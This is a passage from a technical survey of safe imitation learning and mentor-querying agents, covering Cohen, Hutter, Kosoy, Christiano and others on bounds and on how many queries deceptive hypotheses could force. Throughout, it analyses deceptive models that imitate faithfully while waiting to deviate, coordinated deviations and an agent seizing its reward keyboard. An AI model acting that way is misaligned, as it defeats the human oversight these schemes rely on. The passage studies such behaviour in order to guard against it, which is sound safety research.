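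Their remedy, DAgger, lets the learner act and has the expert give the right action for each situation the learner reached. The learner adds these answers to its data, retrains on everything and repeats the process. The extra loss is then about $uH\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. This is a large improvement when the expert can easily recover from the learner's mistakes. But the expert cannot recover from a catastrophe, so $u$ can be as large as $H$, and the extra loss can again grow quadratically in $H$.

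*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth in the worst case, even if it can query the expert. More recent work has found that the picture is better when one policy governs all the steps of an episode. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that if behaviour cloning minimizes log loss and the expert is deterministic, its expected shortfall in reward is at most on the order of

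$$\frac{R \ln N}{n}$$

Here $R$ is the largest possible reward in an episode, $N$ the number of policies in the class and $n$ the number of expert episodes. The episode length does not appear. They also proved that querying the expert gives no further improvement in general.

Others have since identified conditions under which querying the expert helps. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count the individual situations the expert has to judge, and prove that querying reduces this number if mistakes are easy to recover from. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, show that a learner that can query needs only to represent how valuable each action is to the expert, which may be much simpler than representing the expert's whole policy.

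These results depend on the logarithm of the number of policies. For a class of $2^{30}$ policies, $\ln N$ is 20.8, so about 2,080 expert episodes reduce the shortfall to around 1% of $R$, ignoring constants. This is a much weaker kind of guarantee than the one with a constant of $7 \times 10^{46}$, although the number is far smaller. An expected shortfall of 1% still allows the learner to lose everything in one episode out of a hundred. A deceptive policy that wrecks one episode in ten thousand hardly affects the average, and a learner that gets a fresh start can tolerate it. Cohen and colleagues want an imitator that can keep such an event unlikely the first time it could happen.

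### Is imitation safe in general?

In a later paper, Cohen and Hutter argue that advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction, even without a special rule for asking. They reason that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let humanity die out if they did. An imitator that did both would imitate humans terribly and be easy to tell apart from them, but an advanced imitator will probably imitate well.

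In an online discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper, a commenter called Matthew agreed with the conclusion but not with this reason for it. He argued that no human has taken control of humanity because no human has been able to, so we can't learn from history what people would do with that ability. He expected imitators to be safe because they would not be very powerful, not because their motives would be safe. Another participant replied that most people lose interest in more wealth long before they could threaten everyone, and that a good imitator would share this trait. Matthew doubted this and said he would be surprised if fewer than one person in ten wanted ten trillion dollars without the consent of others.

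The objection is a good one, and it also applies to the theorems, which compare the imitator with the demonstrator acting in its place with the same powers. If someone runs a million fast copies of an imitator, the relevant comparison is with a million fast copies of the demonstrator, and no one has seen how those copies of the demonstrator would behave.

Most of the paper rebuts six arguments that imitation is dangerous. One is Christiano's argument that simulated beings could exploit the simplicity prior. Cohen and Hutter point out that these beings must choose which world's data to reproduce, so they need some distribution over worlds that are important and easy to exploit. A hypothesis that draws the data directly from that distribution, without the beings, should be simpler. It also needs no more bits to specify where in the world the data come from, since the beings have to specify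 that too.

If this is right, some honest hypothesis always has more prior weight than the deceptive one. But the argument assumes that a program can describe the distribution directly in fewer bits than it takes to describe a universe whose inhabitants work it out, and Xu's essay suggests otherwise. Neither side has a calculation, so both rely on intuitions about very short programs.

Another rebuttal concerns the deceptively aligned mesa-optimizer of Hubinger and colleagues. In this scenario, a neural network contains one part that imitates humans and an agent that approves the imitation during training while waiting for a chance to deviate. Cohen and Hutter object that such an agent has no reason to develop beliefs about a world that continues after its computation ends. They add that the agent's only useful task during training is to say yes, and "A rock could do that." Training should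 therefore replace the agent with something simpler or put its parameters to better use. They admit that this argument is not conclusive and that it depends on the network's architecture.

This last rebuttal is about gradient descent and has no counterpart in a Bayesian mixture. Bayes' rule changes the weight of a hypothesis but not the hypothesis itself, so a mixture still needs the minimum rule.

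Most of the remaining arguments rest on the assumption that an imitator must contain a powerful planner. In reply to a version by Eliezer Yudkowsky, Cohen and Hutter distinguish computing a plan from carrying it out. An imitator may have to work out what a human would plan, but this only produces a prediction, and nothing connects the planner to the outside world. David Krueger had suggested that "achieve this goal optimally" may be a simpler description of some human actions than "achieve it as a human would". Cohen and Hutter reply that the imitator has to fit all its data, and that a model that acts like a human in most situations and optimally in a few would be needlessly complicated. This makes such a model less likely but does not rule it out.

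Cohen and Hutter limit their conclusion to imitation. They think agents that plan over the long term to maximize reward pose a serious extinction risk, and they want regulators to treat such agents differently from imitators. The most capable systems do not fit neatly into the safer category. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* that the leading language models were by then reinforcement learners that training kept close to a purely predictive base model.

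## How many queries deceptive hypotheses could force

A learner that asks whenever its leading hypotheses disagree stays safe only as long as someone keeps answering. The number of answers it needs depends on how much more prior weight the deceptive hypotheses have than the truth. Under a simplicity prior, if the shortest effective deceptive program is $k$ bits shorter than the true one, it has $2^k$ times the weight. Guesses about $k$ range from below zero to above 100, so the learner could need hardly any queries or more than humanity could ever answer.

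### A gap of 100 bits

In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano imagined models about a trillion bits long and supposed that the true one takes 100 bits more to specify than an effective deceptive one. He thought even a gap as small as 1,000 bits, a billionth of the models' length, would be surprising.

The ratio of weights is then $2^{100}$, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. If the number of queries grows in proportion to the ratio, as it does in the worst case for Kosoy's margin rule, the learner needs about $10^{30}$ queries, which would take 40 trillion years to answer at a billion per second. If the number grows only with the logarithm of the ratio, the learner needs about 100 queries, which one person could answer in an afternoon.

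Cohen objected that a single deceptive model can't force many queries, however much weight it has. Its deviation triggers one query, and the answer interrupts it. The linear query count arises only if many separate models each outweigh the true model and deviate at different times.

Christiano replied that a 100-bit advantage provides that. Appending every possible string of 100 bits to the short program gives $2^{100}$ programs, each as long as the true one and so with about the same weight. If the extra bits do nothing, all the programs deviate at the same time and one query is enough to rule them out. But if the extra bits specify when to deviate, each program can deviate at a different time. Cohen granted that there would be this many programs.

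### After the honest mistakes are gone

Cohen thought that Christiano's figure of $2^{-10^{14}}$ for the prior weight of the truth mattered much less than it seemed, because most of the hypotheses with more prior weight than the truth are just wrong, and early data remove them quickly. If the learner's first observation were a paragraph of text, Cohen would expect at least half of these hypotheses to have predicted something else. As long as each observation removes a constant fraction of them, the number of observations needed grows only with the logarithm of $1/w$. Cohen called this the logarithmic regime.

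The regime ends, if it ever does, when all the models that still have more weight than the truth can predict correctly and err only on purpose, each at its own time. The weight of the truth relative to these models is then roughly its prior weight divided by theirs, without the factor of $2^{-10^{14}}$.

The limit for Kosoy's rule, $\log_2(1/\delta) + \varepsilon/\delta$, has the same two parts. For a trillion-bit model, the logarithmic term alone allows a trillion queries, far more than the 100 mentioned above. But the owner can replace many of these queries with recordings of the demonstrator, because a long written answer can rule out far more than half of the honest but mistaken hypotheses at once. Recordings don't reduce the second term, which comes from the deceptive hypotheses.

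Christiano accepted that learning would be logarithmic at first, but he thought this phase had to end if there were any deceptive models, since a competent deceptive model would deviate less than once in any feasible training period. He wanted a theorem for this step because the argument depended on it. Cohen agreed but suspected that a formal version might just "write out in math what I said in English, and name it Assumption 2". Kosoy proved the theorem for deterministic humans, with the assumption expressed as the number $\varepsilon$.

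### Which program is shorter

Cohen's best guess was that the gap is negative. A deceptive model has to compute the truth to imitate it, and also has to compute when and how to deviate. So the part that computes the truth, used as a model by itself, should be a shorter program than the full deceptive model.

Christiano answered that a part of a program can be longer than the whole if the program computes that part instead of storing it. For example, a program that uses the first million digits of π can contain a short routine that calculates them, although the digits would take 3.3 million bits to write out. Similarly, the shortest program that imitates a person might run another program, then run that program's output as a new program. The new program could be a simulation of the person that is much longer than the original program.

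With π, an honest program can use the same shortcut. Cohen believed this holds in general, so that whatever reasoning the deceptive model uses to compress the human can become the honest model. Christiano thought the whole dispute depended on this claim. In the deceptive program, agents with goals do the compressing, and an honest program may need extra bits to get their skill without their goals. He also pointed out that if Cohen were right, inner alignment would need no further solution, because the owner could use the shortest program that fits the data. Cohen agreed. This was his main view, and he was working on the problem in case it was wrong.

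In a separate exchange with Christiano, Cohen numerically compared a program that simulates agents who take control of its output with an honest program that describes the important data directly. He left out the number of bits needed to locate the learner's own data, which is the same for both.

| What the program has to specify | Cohen's guess (bits) | Range (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with goals emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
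| They emerge before the program's output begins | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess which part of their world becomes the output | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to output predictions of important data | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to deviate | 5 | 1–12 |
| **Deceptive program, total** | 96 | 47–277 |
| **Honest program** | 30 | 18–100 |

With the central guesses, the deceptive program is 66 bits longer and the problem disappears. If every guess is set to the end of its range that most favours deception, the deceptive program is 53 bits shorter and the linear rule allows about $9 \times 10^{15}$ queries. Cohen thought that errors in the ranges would mostly go in the same direction, which makes this extreme unlikely. The ranges are also modest, since he gave only even odds that each guess would fall within its range after another hour of thought.

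Christiano's main objection was that a deceptive program could search many possible worlds for messages that their inhabitants had left for it. The program would then need far fewer bits for the first three rows of the table. Cohen accepted that this would save many bits. His first guess was that the number of bits needed to search for such messages would be within 8 to 15 of the number needed to search for important data. Christiano thought the messages were extremely likely to be easier to specify. He also read the last two decision rows as implying that only one such civilization in a million would try to influence a predictor, which he found surprisingly low. He argued that a program that looks for deliberate messages could avoid most of the bits in those two rows. If the only remaining difference is 8 to 15 bits in favour of deception, the linear rule allows between 256 and about 33,000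 queries.

Kosoy tried to shrink the gap by changing the prior. She had first argued that a large gap would be evidence that we live in a deceptive simulation, which would be a bigger problem than AI risk. She withdrew this argument after realizing that the deceptive hypothesis can save most of its bits on the "bridge rules", which specify where in the universe the learner's data come from. Her new prior draws the laws of physics from a simplicity prior but generates the bridge rules with a random machine that is probably very large. Complicated bridge rules then reduce an honest hypothesis's prior probability only slightly, so the deceptive one gains little by shortening them.

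Christiano found this approach "scary", because any other flaw in the prior might give an attacker an advantage. For example, agents inside a hypothesis may have found a better programming language to base the prior on. Kosoy thought most flaws would cancel out, because a biased prior favours simulated universes that share its bias, and agents who evolved there would tend to attack universes like their own instead of ours. She expected she could turn her proposal into a theorem, but the discussion contains no proof.

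### Whether deceptive hypotheses would spread out

A large gap makes it possible for deceptive models to force a huge number of queries, but only if they deviate at different times. Suppose there are three deceptive models of the warehouse guard, three shipments, and an owner who is willing to answer two queries. If all three models deviate at the first shipment, one answer removes them all. If each deviates at a different shipment, the owner's two answers remove the first two models, and the third leaves the gate open.

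Cohen argued that spreading out their attacks over time is a public good for deceptive models. It helps the group exhaust the owner, but the models that attack first gain nothing from it. Since some moments are much better for an attack than others, he expected many models to attack at the same times. A single query can then remove many models, which keeps the number of queries close to logarithmic.

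Christiano thought that competent models would avoid choosing the same target as the others. If the learner is almost certain to query at the largest shipment and less likely to query at a smaller one, the smaller one is the better target. Cohen compared this to price competition, in which firms drive their profits to zero even though all of them would prefer high prices. Christiano replied that the firms in this analogy have more countries to sell in than there are competitors, so they have no reason to all sell in the same one.

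Christiano then turned this into a rough bound. If the owner will answer a billion queries and there are a billion competent deceptive models, the owner should expect to lose at least as much as the billionth-best opportunity for deception is worth. Otherwise, one of the top billion opportunities went unguarded and some model made a mistake by not taking it. If the learner queries at random, a similar argument with two billion models gives a lower bound of half the harm of the two-billionth-best opportunity. He noted that this was not fully formal, because it assumes that no single model has much influence on when the learner asks.

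Cohen rejected that assumption. The models predict first and a deviation triggers the query, so the learner doesn't decide in advance which moments to guard. While the true model is in the top set, every deviation fails, however many came before it. A deceptive model can then only nudge the learner towards things the demonstrator might have done anyway, or wait in case the owner eventually tires of answering and makes the learner less cautious.

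Christiano's argument applies to an owner who stops answering after a fixed number of queries, and Cohen's applies to one who never stops. The owner who never stops is safe from the deviations but could have to answer $10^{30}$ queries if the models spread out. Cohen's case against that is the public-good argument, which is about incentives and doesn't prove anything about the programs that actually have high prior weight.

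Evan Hubinger, first author on *Risks from Learned Optimization*, thought deceptive models might coordinate. Cohen answered that they act once and have no causal contact with each other. A model that waits benefits from the others' sacrifices just as much as a cooperator does, so cooperating would mean helping everyone indiscriminately, which he considered bad under any decision theory. Hubinger pointed out that the class also contains cooperative models, since one can write them down. Cohen replied that if such models don't arise naturally from simple programs, they need extra bits to specify their cooperation, which lowers their prior weight.

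Another commenter suggested that the models might share enough goals to help each other without an agreement. A model might prefer a guarantee that another deceptive model takes control to a 0.1% chance of taking control itself. Cohen thought that a few models might have such preferences, but that most would place little value on either outcome.

Hubinger also described another kind of coordination, in which the deceptive models imitate the truth perfectly until the learner no longer consults it, then all deviate at once. Perfect imitation leaves the ratio of weights unchanged, so it can't push the truth out of the top set, but the truth may never have been in the set. One participant gave an example with $10^{10}$ equally weighted policies, all but one of which would kill the demonstrator at the same moment. With $\alpha = 10^{-4}$, the top set holds only 10,000 of them, and if the learner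 breaks ties at random, the true policy has a one-in-a-million chance of being included. With $\alpha = 10^{-11}$, the set holds them all, and the learner queries the demonstrator in time. So a coordinated attack forces only one query, but the learner needs a very small $\alpha$ to make that query in time.

### What human oversight could supply

Suppose an owner employs 1,000 people who each answer one query a minute for 2,000 hours a year, for a total of 120 million queries a year. The table, which omits the logarithmic term, compares this total with the $2^k$ queries under the linear rule and the $2^{2k}$ queries under the squared rule that Christiano conjectured for humans who act partly at random.

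| Gap $k$ | Linear rule | Time for the team | Squared rule | Time for the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 1 | 1 minute | 1 | 1 minute |
| 10 bits | 1,024 | about 1 minute | 1.0 million | 17 hours |
| 30 bits | 1.1 billion | 9 years | $1.2 \times 10^{18}$ | 10 billion years |
| 100 bits | $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ | $10^{22}$ years | $1.6 \times 10^{60}$ | $10^{52}$ years |

In ten years, the team could cover a gap of about 30 bits under the linear rule or 15 bits under the squared rule. Hiring a thousand times as many people would add only 10 or 5 bits, respectively. In a later exchange with Kosoy, Christiano also arrived at 30 bits, writing that methods like hers stop working once deceptive hypotheses have more than 99.9999999% of the probability. He assigned a significant probability to a gap of 100 bits or more, and believed that Eliezer Yudkowsky did too.

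The linear column is proved for deterministic humans, given correct values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, and the deliveries example shows that the worst case is about that bad. The squared column is a conjecture. For humans who act at random, the proved result is the far weaker Theorem 1 of Cohen and colleagues. With two actions, $\alpha = 2^{-20}$, and a weight of $2^{-10}$ left on the truth after early data, its limit on the sum of cubed query probabilities is about $6 \times 10^{22}$. Cohen was 75% confident that a related weakness, in how closely the theorems tie the imitator's risk of catastrophe to the demonstrator's, came from the method of proof and not from the algorithm. Nobody in the discussion derived a value for $k$.

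High accuracy also requires queries. Christiano estimated that the learner would need at least on the order of 100 queries to keep the probability of a catastrophe within 1% of the demonstrator's, and at least a million to keep it within one part in a million. Cohen doubted that any method could do better. Christiano wanted such precision for schemes that combine the work of very many imitated humans, in which small errors add up. He left open whether to add this number of queries to the number the gap requires or multiply the two. With a gap of 10 bits and a tolerance of one in a million, the linear rule would give about a million queries if they are added and a billion if they are multiplied.

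Cohen preferred to judge the learner by the long-run share of decisions on which it makes a query. By this standard, the learner succeeds if deceptive models' attempts are delayed long enough, even if each attempt eventually forces a query. A billion queries are only 0.1% of a trillion decisions. With a gap of 100 bits, though, the linear rule would permit a query on all trillion decisions.

Christiano also had reservations beyond the query count. When asked about Cohen's and Kosoy's research in *AMA* in 2021, he said he did not expect to apply such algorithms directly to alignment, partly because exact imitation is impractical. He hoped that work on these formal problems would produce something useful, since they share some of the difficulties of the full alignment problem.

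## Agents that ask a mentor before acting

An agent that seeks reward has to predict the consequences of its own actions, including actions nobody has tried, whereas an imitator only has to predict what its demonstrator would do. Bounds on a mixture's total error don't limit how wrong its predictions about untried actions can be, and testing those predictions by trial and error can be catastrophic. Several researchers have therefore designed agents that let a human mentor act for them when they are unsure.

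### The action nobody tries

A predictor sees the outcome of every round, whatever it predicted. An agent sees only the results of the action it took. (John Wentworth made an exception for worlds that react to a predictor's output, and an agent's world always does.)

Suppose an agent decides each night which of two docks a warehouse will use. The old dock brings a reward of 0.6 a night, and the new one would bring 1. The true world-model $T$ predicts both correctly. The deceptive world-model $D$ makes the same prediction for the old dock but predicts that using the new one even once would ruin the warehouse and leave a reward of 0 forever. If each has half the weight, the new dock has an expected reward of 0.5 a night, so the agent uses the old one. $T$ and $D$ give the same probability to everything that happens there, so their weights stay at one half. Although the mixture has lost no bits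 after ten thousand nights, the agent has missed 40% of the reward it could have had.

The opposite error is worse. Suppose the new dock really leads to ruin, and $D$ predicts a reward of 1 there. If $D$ has more than 60% of the weight, the agent uses the new dock. $D$ loses all its weight that night, but the warehouse is already gone, even though the mixture has made only one error, well within its limit.

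Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that untested predictions can determine an agent's behavior. They studied AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent, which predicts with a mixture over all computable environments and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. For any computable policy $\pi$, even a foolish one, they construct a "dogmatic prior" that puts most of its weight on a single world-model. This model makes the same predictions as the rest of the mixture while the agent follows $\pi$, but predicts zero reward forever after the first deviation. If the model has a share $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ of the weight, the expected reward from deviating is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ of the maximum. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, AIXI follows $\pi$ for as long as it expects $\pi$ to earn more than 1% of the maximum reward. The model keeps its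 99% share during this time because the agent never does anything that could contradict it.

In pure prediction, choosing a bad programming language for the simplicity prior adds only a constant number of errors. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI has no such guarantee. It learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but generally not of other actions.

One remedy is to explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one world-model at random from its posterior and acts as if that model were true. This would soon expose a false warning about the new dock, but it would ruin the warehouse if the warning were true.

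*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) reduces the dilemma to two possible worlds. In one, action $a$ gives a reward of 1 every round and action $b$ leads to a trap, a state in which the reward is 0 forever. In the other, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can't do well in both. If it picks at random, it has an even chance of entering the trap on its first move.

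In richer worlds, an agent that keeps exploring will eventually find the traps. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) considers agents whose expected reward approaches the best attainable in every computable environment. Such an agent has to keep trying everything. The paper proves that, unless the environment offers nearly maximal reward forever, every event either eventually happens or becomes permanently out of the agent's reach. These events include the agent's own destruction, so the agent ends up either destroyed or too incapacitated to destroy itself. The optimality criterion doesn't count this as a failure, because it compares the agent with the best policy from its current position, and inside a trap all policies do equally badly.

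Cohen and colleagues responded with Mentee, an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor and asks more often when it expects to learn more. In a simple simulated environment with a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and the agents that explored for themselves.

### Assuming the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) applies an approach similar to that of the imitation learner described earlier to models of the world. The agent adds world-models to a set in descending order of posterior weight until their combined weight exceeds a fixed share $\beta$. For each policy, it finds the lowest expected reward under any model in the set. It then follows the policy for which this worst case is best.

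In the dock example, suppose there is also a model $M$ that is only slightly wrong:

| | Posterior weight | Reward at the old dock | Reward at the new dock |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T$ | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| $M$ | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| $D$ | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 |

An ordinary Bayesian agent would expect 0.87 from the new dock and use it. With $\beta = 0.85$, the top set contains only $T$ and $M$, so the worst case for the new dock is 0.9 and the pessimistic agent uses it too. With $\beta = 0.95$, the set also includes $D$, so the worst case falls to 0 and the agent stays with the old dock.

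Here the agent loses reward by being cautious, because $D$ is wrong. If $D$ instead predicted a reward for an action that would actually lead to ruin, caution would save the warehouse. As long as the true model $T$ is in the top set, the worst case can't be better than what $T$ predicts, so a deceptive model can make an action look worse than it is but not better.

The mentor corrects the agent's excessive caution. Each round, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its posteriors and calculates what that mentor would earn in that world. It defers to the real mentor if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. It also defers whenever every action has a worst-case value of zero. Suppose the agent with $\beta = 0.95$ is sure that the mentor would use the new dock, and its margin is uniform between 0 and 2. It then defers with probability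 $0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.15$, or about 17%. When it defers, the mentor uses the new dock and earns 1, which contradicts both $M$ and $D$. From then on, the agent uses the new dock by itself.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring tends to zero. They assume that the agent's classes contain the true world-model and the mentor's policy, and that the true reward never falls below some positive minimum. Their results don't include a rate, because traps make regret bounds impossible in environments this general.

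### Events without precedent

The safety theorem for these agents uses the mechanism behind the dogmatic prior as a safeguard. Let $E$ be any event that has not happened yet, such as a fire in the warehouse. Let $\mu$ be the true world-model and $\mu_E$ a model that agrees with $\mu$ until $E$ happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. Until $E$ happens, no data can lower the weight of $\mu_E$ relative to that of $\mu$.

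While $\mu_E$ is in the top set, any action that would bring about $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. If some other action has a positive worst case, the agent prefers that one, and if none has, it defers. So the agent can cause $E$ only if $\mu_E$ drops out of the set, which requires its posterior weight to fall to $1-\beta$ or less. That weight falls only in proportion to the weight of the truth, and the truth rarely loses much. If $w(\mu_E)$ is the prior weight of $\mu_E$, then

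$$\Pr(\text{the agent itself ever causes } E \text{ for the first time}) \le \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

The owner doesn't have to describe $E$ or even think of it. The model class only has to contain $\mu_E$, so its programs must have enough time and memory to check whether $E$ has happened.

If the truth has prior weight $2^{-30}$ and describing $E$ takes another 20 bits, $\mu_E$ has prior weight $2^{-50}$. The top set must then cover all but $2^{-60}$ of the posterior to keep the risk below one in 1,024. The same setting simultaneously protects against every event that takes at most 20 bits to describe, because protection against any of them fails only if the truth loses most of its weight.

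This much caution makes the agent avoid all new events, even harmless ones. One model in the class predicts zero reward from the thousandth night on, whatever the agent does. If that model is in the top set that night, every action has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent has to call the mentor. The mentor keeps the warehouse running, which disproves the model. Cohen and Hutter offer no tractable algorithm for a powerful agent of this kind, and they note that Gaskett found extreme pessimism more harmful than helpful in earlier experiments.

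They also argue informally that pessimism would discourage an agent from seizing control of its own reward. Suppose a human operator types in the reward. One world-model predicts that reward is whatever number someone enters at the keyboard, and another predicts that it reflects how satisfied the operator is. Both fit the data as long as nobody tampers with the keyboard. An ordinary Bayesian agent might take over the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models uses the lower estimate, which comes from the second model, because it predicts that a takeover would make the operator unhappy and so yield low reward.

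A small example in the paper shows a gap in the safety theorem. The mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, and the reward is 1 for heads and 1/2 for tails. Cohen and Hutter prove that, for any $\beta$, the agent will choose heads more than half the time in the long run. This increases its reward, but an outside observer testing the coin will eventually be 99% certain that it is biased, which would rarely happen if the mentor made every choice.

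The observer's certainty is an unprecedented event, so with $\beta$ close to one the agent is unlikely to cause it directly. Yet it happens with probability one. These results are compatible because the theorem allows the mentor to take the last step. The agent brings the evidence close to the threshold, and one of the mentor's flips pushes it over. Similarly, a mentor who would never start a fire in an ordinary warehouse might start one by switching on the lights in a warehouse that the agent has filled with fuel. The mentor therefore has to be safe even in unfamiliar situations that the agent creates.

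### Delegating to a sane advisor

Kosoy makes stronger assumptions and gets a rate. The agent has a list of $N$ hypotheses with equal prior weights, one of which is true. Each hypothesis describes the world and the policy of an advisor, who serves as the mentor. The world is a finite Markov decision process, meaning it has finitely many states and the next state depends only on the current state and action. In each round the agent either acts or delegates the choice to the advisor.

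The advisor must be what Kosoy calls $\epsilon$-sane, meaning that it never enters a trap and, in every state, takes the best long-term action with probability greater than $\epsilon$. Its other actions can be mediocre. According to *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, an earlier version of the theory required the best action to be the advisor's most likely one.

The algorithm uses the advisor's sanity to test for traps, since any action the advisor would sometimes take in the current state is safe. At the start of each interval, the agent draws a hypothesis from its posterior and starts following the best policy for it. Before each action, the agent checks whether any remaining hypothesis gives the advisor zero probability of taking that action, and delegates if one does. It also discards any hypothesis whose posterior weight falls below a threshold $\eta$, since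 otherwise even a extremely unlikely hypothesis could block an action.

In the example with two swapped worlds, the agent starts with both hypotheses. In each world the advisor would avoid the action that leads to the trap, so no action passes the test and the agent delegates. The advisor takes $a$, which eliminates the world in which $a$ leads to the trap. The agent therefore learns which world it is in after one delegation, without the even chance of falling into the trap that trial and error would have carried.

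A deceptive hypothesis that recommends a trap fails the test as long as the true hypothesis remains. It can also stop the agent from taking a good action by predicting that the action is a trap. The agent then delegates, and each time, the advisor has a chance of more than $\epsilon$ of taking the good action and refuting the prediction. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the hypothesis has less than a 1% chance of surviving 90 delegations.

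The limit on delegations comes from information theory. The agent's initial uncertainty is $\ln N$ nats. Each delegation is expected to remove an amount on the order of $\eta\epsilon$, because hypotheses with a combined weight of at least $\eta$ disagree about what the advisor might do. So the expected number of delegations is on the order of

$$\frac{\ln N}{\eta\,\epsilon}$$

Lowering $\eta$ increases the number of delegations but reduces the risk that the agent discards the true hypothesis, which is at most about $\eta N$. With $N = 1{,}000$ hypotheses and $\epsilon = 0.05$, keeping this risk to 0.1% requires $\eta = 10^{-6}$. The formula then gives about 140 million delegations, ignoring a constant factor.

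To state the final result, let $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$ be the agent's planning horizon, where $\gamma$ is the factor by which it discounts each further step. With suitable parameters, the average reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount on the order of

$$\left( \frac{N^6 \ln N \left(\frac{1}{\epsilon} + |\mathcal{A}|\right)(\bar{t}+1)}{h} \right)^{1/4}$$

Here $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $\bar t$ measures how much harm a recoverable mistake does. The number of delegations grows only as $h^{1/4}$. An advisor who chooses well one time in twenty can therefore be enough for nearly optimal behaviour, whereas the pessimistic agent is guaranteed only to match its mentor.

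The bound depends heavily on $N$. With 1,000 hypotheses, two actions and $\epsilon = 0.05$, it drops below 1, the largest possible shortfall, only when the horizon exceeds about $10^{20}$ steps. A mixture's error limit for the same 1,000 hypotheses is ten. Kosoy expected other bounds to be possible, for example in terms of the number of states and actions.

### Survival as a product

Both of these agents need a Bayesian posterior over whole worlds, which is usually intractable to compute. The agent in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) doesn't need one. It judges whether a situation is familiar by its distance from situations in which the mentor has already answered.

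In each round the agent sees a situation and either acts or queries the mentor. The payoff of an action is the probability of getting through the round without a catastrophe. The chance of surviving every round is the product of the payoffs, so an agent with a payoff of 0.999 in every round has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds, despite its high average payoff. Regret here is the mentor's chance of surviving every round minus the agent's. This total regret must go to zero as the number of rounds $T$ grows, whereas ordinary online learning only requires the average regret per round to go to zero. The agent never observes payoffs, because in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

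The key assumption is local generalization. Each situation is a point in $n$-dimensional space. Suppose the agent copies an action the mentor took in another situation, instead of the action the mentor would take in the current one. The resulting change in payoff is at most a constant $L$ times the distance between the two situations.

Access to a mentor is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of queries grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the worst-case regret tends to 1, the largest possible value. Their construction divides the interval from 0 to 1 into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk, which is greatest in the middle and zero at the edges. Knowing the right action in one section does not help the agent choose in the next.

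With $L = 1$ and 10,000 sections, a wrong action has at most a one in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. But an agent that faces a million randomly placed situations and makes only 100 queries has to guess in at least 99% of the sections. It therefore chooses wrongly about half a million times and has about a four in a million chance of surviving, while the mentor is certain to survive.

The construction works because the mentor could follow any pattern of actions. Plaut and colleagues therefore make the usual online-learning assumption that the mentor's policy comes from a known class simple enough to learn. One measure of this simplicity is the Littlestone dimension, the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner. For a class of $N$ policies, it is at most $\log_2 N$, by the halving argument. A weaker condition is finite VC dimension, which limits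 how many situations the policies in the class can label in every possible way. Finite VC dimension is enough when the situations come from distributions that are not too concentrated, so that an adversary can't choose them exactly.

For such classes, an algorithm based on Hedge works. Hedge is a standard method that gives each policy a weight and lowers it whenever the policy disagrees with the mentor. The agent queries the mentor in a small, random share of rounds to keep these weights up to date. In the remaining rounds, it draws a policy according to the weights and takes the action this policy proposes if the mentor has taken the same action in a sufficiently similar situation. Otherwise, it queries the mentor.

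Hedge limits the number of wrong actions, and the similarity check limits the harm each can do. With one-dimensional situations, $L = 1$ and a million rounds, the bound is about 100 wrong actions, ignoring constants and logarithms. Each reduces the chance of survival by at most one in 10,000, for a total of at most 1%. In general, with $n$-dimensional situations and $T$ rounds, the regret is on the order of $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, again up to logarithms, and the share of rounds with a query is on the order of $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$, so both go to zero as $T$ grows.

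The similarity check doesn't depend on the weights. Suppose a deceptive policy has gained nearly all the weight and proposes leaving the gate open when a valuable shipment arrives. If the guard has never left the gate open when asked, the agent has no similar case and has to query. If the guard has left it open on ordinary nights, the protection depends on whether the distance measure counts a night with a shipment as different. A measure that ignored what was in the yard would let the deceptive policy through. It would also violate local generalization, because an open gate is far more dangerous on some nights than on others that are identical under that measure.

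### When mistakes change the future

In the 2024 model, the agent and mentor face the same sequence of situations, so an agent that got into a bad position would only have to do as well there as the mentor would. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) removes this assumption. The agent and mentor start in the same place, but the situations each faces afterwards depend on its own actions. The agent must also earn reward, not just avoid catastrophe.

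The proof consists of three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one. It starts with any good algorithm for ordinary online learning, where feedback arrives in every round. The first reduction adapts a known technique to show that the algorithm still works with feedback only from random queries. The second adds the similarity check so that the algorithm avoids catastrophe in the sense of the 2024 paper.

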